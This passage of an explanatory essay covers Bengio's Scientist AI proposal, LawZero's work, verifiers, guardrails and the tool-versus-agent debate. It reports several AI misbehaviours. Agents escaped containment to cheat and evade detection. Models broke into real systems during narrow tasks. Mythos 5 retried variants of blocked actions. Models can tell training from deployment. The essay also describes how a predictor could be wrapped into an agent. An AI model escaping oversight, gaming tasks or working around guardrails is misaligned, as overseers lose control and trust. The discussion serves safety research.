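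Benjamin Jones's model of bottlenecks gives a rough idea of how much speed people would give up by keeping the jobs of choosing questions and approving experiments. Suppose infinitely productive machines do everything else, including the laboratory work. If those two jobs account for 10% of today's research spending, progress could still become 100 times as fast (with the model's parameter θ at −1).

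Waiting for a person's approval matters most where experiments are quick. If someone takes half an hour to approve each experiment, a week-long battery test takes 0.3% longer, but a six-minute computer run takes six times as long. Agents therefore have a much bigger advantage in AI research than in battery chemistry.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal, a system called Scientist AI. It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the data and gives each a probability. A separate *inference machine* uses the theories to answer questions, and gives its answers as probabilities.

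The world model weighs theories by Bayes' rule, with a preference for short ones:

P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−*L*) · P(data | theory),

where *L* is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely, so it has to fit the data much better to catch up.

The inference machine averages the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's probability, instead of relying only on the most probable theory. Suppose engineers ask whether a new battery cell will catch fire if they charge it quickly. One theory has a probability of 70% and implies a 1% risk of fire, and a rival theory has a probability of 30% and implies a 40% risk. The weighted average is 12.7%. A system that used only the likelier theory would report a 1% risk, and the engineers might go ahead with fast charging.

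Nobody can list every possible theory, so both parts would be neural networks that approximate the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing, but the world model could still miss a good theory. They compare searching for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They would start the system with every theory human scientists have proposed, but that wouldn't guarantee that it finds better ones. Researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

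### Why it would not want anything

According to Bengio and colleagues, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI would have the intelligence, few ways to act and no preferences. Several features of the design serve this purpose:

- The system learns from a fixed collection of data. Nothing that happens after it answers a question can raise its training score, so training never rewards it for influencing people.
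- Each question has one correct probability, which follows from the data and the starting assumptions. The system therefore has no freedom to pick an answer for its effects. Self-contradictory questions have no single correct answer, so a filter has to reject them.
- The system keeps no memory between questions in which it could store a plan.
- The data distinguish claims from facts. If a manufacturer writes that an electrolyte is safe, the system learns that the manufacturer wrote this, and treats the safety of the electrolyte as a separate unknown.

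The last feature is meant to avoid a problem with language models, which may pick up human goals by learning to continue human text. Scientist AI would explain why people write what they do without learning to imitate them.

If Mickey had such a system instead of the enchanted broom, it could estimate how likely each action was to fill the cauldron or flood the workshop, but it would not fetch any water.

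### Choosing an experiment

A system without goals of its own can still rank experiments by how much they would reduce its uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* · log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the probabilities *p* of the theories. Two equally likely theories have an entropy of 1 bit. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result.

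Suppose a laboratory has a promising solid electrolyte, and it is equally likely that lithium ions or unwanted electrons carry the current. The table compares three tests, using made-up probabilities.

| Test and possible result | Probability if ions carry the current | Probability if electrons do | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard meter gives a high reading | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Conductivity rises when the sample is heated | 80% | 40% | 0.12 bits |
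| Current dies away between electrodes that block ions | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

In the last test, the current dies away half the time. Either result leaves one theory with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%, an entropy of 0.47 bits. The gain is therefore 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. The standard meter gives no information about the question, but a system that aimed at high readings would keep using it.

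Real laboratories have far too many possible experiments to compare them all. Bengio and colleagues would train one network to estimate the information gain and another to propose experiments, with more informative ones appearing more often. The first network would learn from simulations. A program picks an experiment, draws a theory from the world model, draws a result that the theory predicts, and calculates

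log₂ [P(result | theory) / P(result)].

If ions carry the current and it dies away, the gain is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. Averaging over many simulated theories and results gives the expected gain of 0.53 bits. People would then run the chosen experiment, or simulate it, and add the result to the data.

The information gained from a test shrinks as the answer becomes clearer. Once the laboratory is 99% sure that ions carry the current, the same test yields only about 0.025 bits. A simple rule could stop the tests at that point, which would avoid the endless measuring that a system maximising certainty might do. But information gain doesn't measure whether a question is worth asking, since counting the grains of sand on a beach would also reduce uncertainty. People would still have to choose the questions, so Scientist AI would not be an automated researcher on its own.

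### What LawZero has done since

Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero intended to use for training and testing core components (LawZero, 2026). LawZero announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, according to Soltys (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

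So far, LawZero has mostly published theory. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more formal design. Its Explainer component suggests statements that might help answer a question, and its Predictor component estimates how likely they are to be true. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might suggest a proof sketch, and the Predictor would assess its steps. Ordinary code around these components decides which answers to release. The paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but it gives no finished method for carrying out that step.

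LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models, though not on Scientist AI. Its researchers disturbed the internal activity of models from three families while they processed one of several sentences, then asked which sentence it was. The models could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances, dropout, is a technique that developers have used in training, so a model that notices it might be able to distinguish training from real use. That could be a problem for anyone who relies on a model behaving the same way in both.

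### Services, verifiers and limited tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed *comprehensive AI services*, in which many AI services divide the work. In a battery project, one service might search the literature, another suggest compositions and a third write instructions for the furnace. Each would have a fixed budget of time and computing, deliver its product and stop. Developing new services would itself be a service, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system improving itself. People could still use the services to build agents, but progress would not depend on agents.

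AlphaFold and the AI hurricane models fit this description well. The language models of 2026 fit it less well, because companies use the same general model to plan, write code and review papers. In Drexler's design, someone or something also has to do the tasks that connect the others, such as deciding what to do after a failed experiment. If people do these tasks, they may slow the research down, but an AI service that did them for months would look a lot like an agent.

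In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues would allow a powerful system to propose actions but require proof that they are safe. Their design has three parts: a mathematical model of how actions affect the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks proposals against both. For a battery laboratory, the world model might describe how cells heat up, and the specification might require the chance of any cell passing 150 °C to stay below one in a million. The verifier would approve a charging plan only with a proof that the plan meets this limit.

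Like the proof checkers that mathematicians use, the verifier can check a plan even if its source is unreliable. But a proof about a battery depends on a model of the battery, and if the model leaves out a faulty seal, the verifier can approve a plan that starts a fire. A general specification of harm would be even harder to write than a temperature limit. Bengio, also a co-author of this proposal, would have Scientist AI handle such uncertainty by averaging over theories and over different readings of a safety rule. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

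Soares accepted that people might build agents, but thought they should start with limited tasks before attempting anything as ambitious as giving a machine human values. For example, a system might be asked to make 20 samples by Friday with one furnace. It would have little to gain from acquiring more furnaces, and people could inspect the samples before setting the next task.

In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real systems while pursuing a narrow task, which exposed a weakness in this idea. Tasks therefore need limits on methods as well as goals.

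### Is running experiments already acting?

A system that picks an experiment, reads the result and picks the next one seems to be an agent already, with information as its goal, and it might find harmful ways to get it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could try to tamper with its sources. They suggest barring it from proposing experiments that involve tampering, and having it reason about a hypothetical world that its own computations do not affect.

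The paper's main reply is that the predictor only calculates probabilities and people decide what to do. That reply doesn't cover a laboratory where robots carry out every suggestion automatically. For such cases, the paper accepts narrow agents, such as one that runs a drug-discovery robot and knows little about anything else, with Scientist AI checking the agents' actions.

The dispute is therefore partly about degree. A robot that can only mix and heat powders in a sealed box has few ways to do harm, whether or not anyone calls it an agent. In virology, the experiment could be dangerous, so even a system that only recommends experiments would need a strict check.

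### Competition from agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act. An agent doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval, so it is faster and cheaper. It may also become more intelligent, because it can choose what data to collect and which calculations and experiments to run.

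Choosing experiments by information gain partly answers the second point, since it lets a non-agent choose its data too. But Scientist AI's design limits how it can learn from those experiments. Results that follow from its own answers can enter its training only as data for a later run, whereas an ordinary agent can revise its notes and try again within minutes. People could include new results in their next question, but Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding the system its own outputs and new observations in this way could turn it into an agent.

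The economic argument has held up well so far, since the leading AI companies are all building agents. LawZero partly accepts this. It plans to use Scientist AI first as a *guardrail*, which estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Companies could then keep their agents and add some protection. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, so LawZero would have to keep up with companies that are spending far more.

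Branwen's argument is weaker where agents save little time. A drug company whose trial takes two years loses almost no time by having a person approve the design, and regulators would require it anyway.

### Goals inside a predictor

A predictor can influence the world because people act on its answers. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. A prediction that the bank is safe might also come true. A system rewarded for accuracy would then have a reason to choose whichever prediction made events easier to predict.

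Scientist AI's training never uses the consequences of its own predictions, so it isn't rewarded for making predictions that cause themselves to come true. People could also ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer. If several different predictions would each come true once made, Bengio and colleagues propose that the surrounding code choose between them using rules that people can inspect.

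A harder question is whether training could produce a predictor with hidden goals by accident. The 2026 paper answers with a theorem:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* · *R*.

A predictor is dangerous if using it, even with its guardrail, raises the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The paper groups predictors by how well they score in training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small, because training contains no signal that favours harm.

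They also expect *R* to be tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's messages and would have to wrongly approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

The paper presents that number only as an illustration, and independence between errors is a poor assumption for neural networks. If one predictor in a thousand had learned that flattery is harmless, it might make all 10,000 errors for that same reason, and the share of predictors making them all would be 1 in 1,000. The theorem does not need independence, but nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Researchers could train many predictors and look for dangerous ones, which might show that *R* is large but could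 not prove that it is small.

The argument therefore gives a reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in systems rewarded for results, but it doesn't show how many fewer. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several predictors.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short program could turn a good predictor into an agent. It would query the predictor for what a skilled person would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, add the result to the next query and repeat. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They propose that a second copy of Scientist AI block dangerous questions and answers, and say that security, laws and international treaties would also be needed. A guardrail would not stop someone who has a copy of the system and can remove the guardrail.

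LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that LawZero is also working on extending its predictor into agentic systems, which the safety argument does not cover. These systems' goals would be written in code that people can read, whereas today's agents learn their objectives in ways that are hard to inspect. A wrong goal would therefore be easier to find, though people could still write one.

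### The research agents of 2026

Scientist AI has no research record yet, unlike the agents that laboratories used in 2026. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem and those that reduced bad behaviour in a language model both made long series of attempts and corrections. Having a person approve every step would have slowed them greatly.

In both cases people chose the goal, and a program could measure success. The Fermat project was close to what Dalrymple and colleagues propose, since anyone who trusted the proof checker and the statement of the theorem didn't have to trust the agents. Mathematics is an unusually easy case because the verifier needs only the rules of logic, not a model of the physical world.

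A proof checker examines the result but not what the agents do to get it. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Agents that behave this way could still produce a correct result. Scientist AI's guardrail and Dalrymple's verifier are meant to examine actions before they take effect.

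In the earlier example, an agent that committed a violation in 3.1% of tempting situations had a 79% chance of committing at least one across 50 such situations. Such a guardrail, if it blocked 95% of violations, would cut this chance to about 7%. But Mythos 5 often responded to a blocked action by trying a similar one. If an agent tried up to five versions of each forbidden action, and the guardrail had an independent 95% chance of blocking each version, the chance of at least one violation would rise to about 30%. A laboratory could lower it again by stopping the agent after the first blocked attempt, though this would interrupt some legitimate work.
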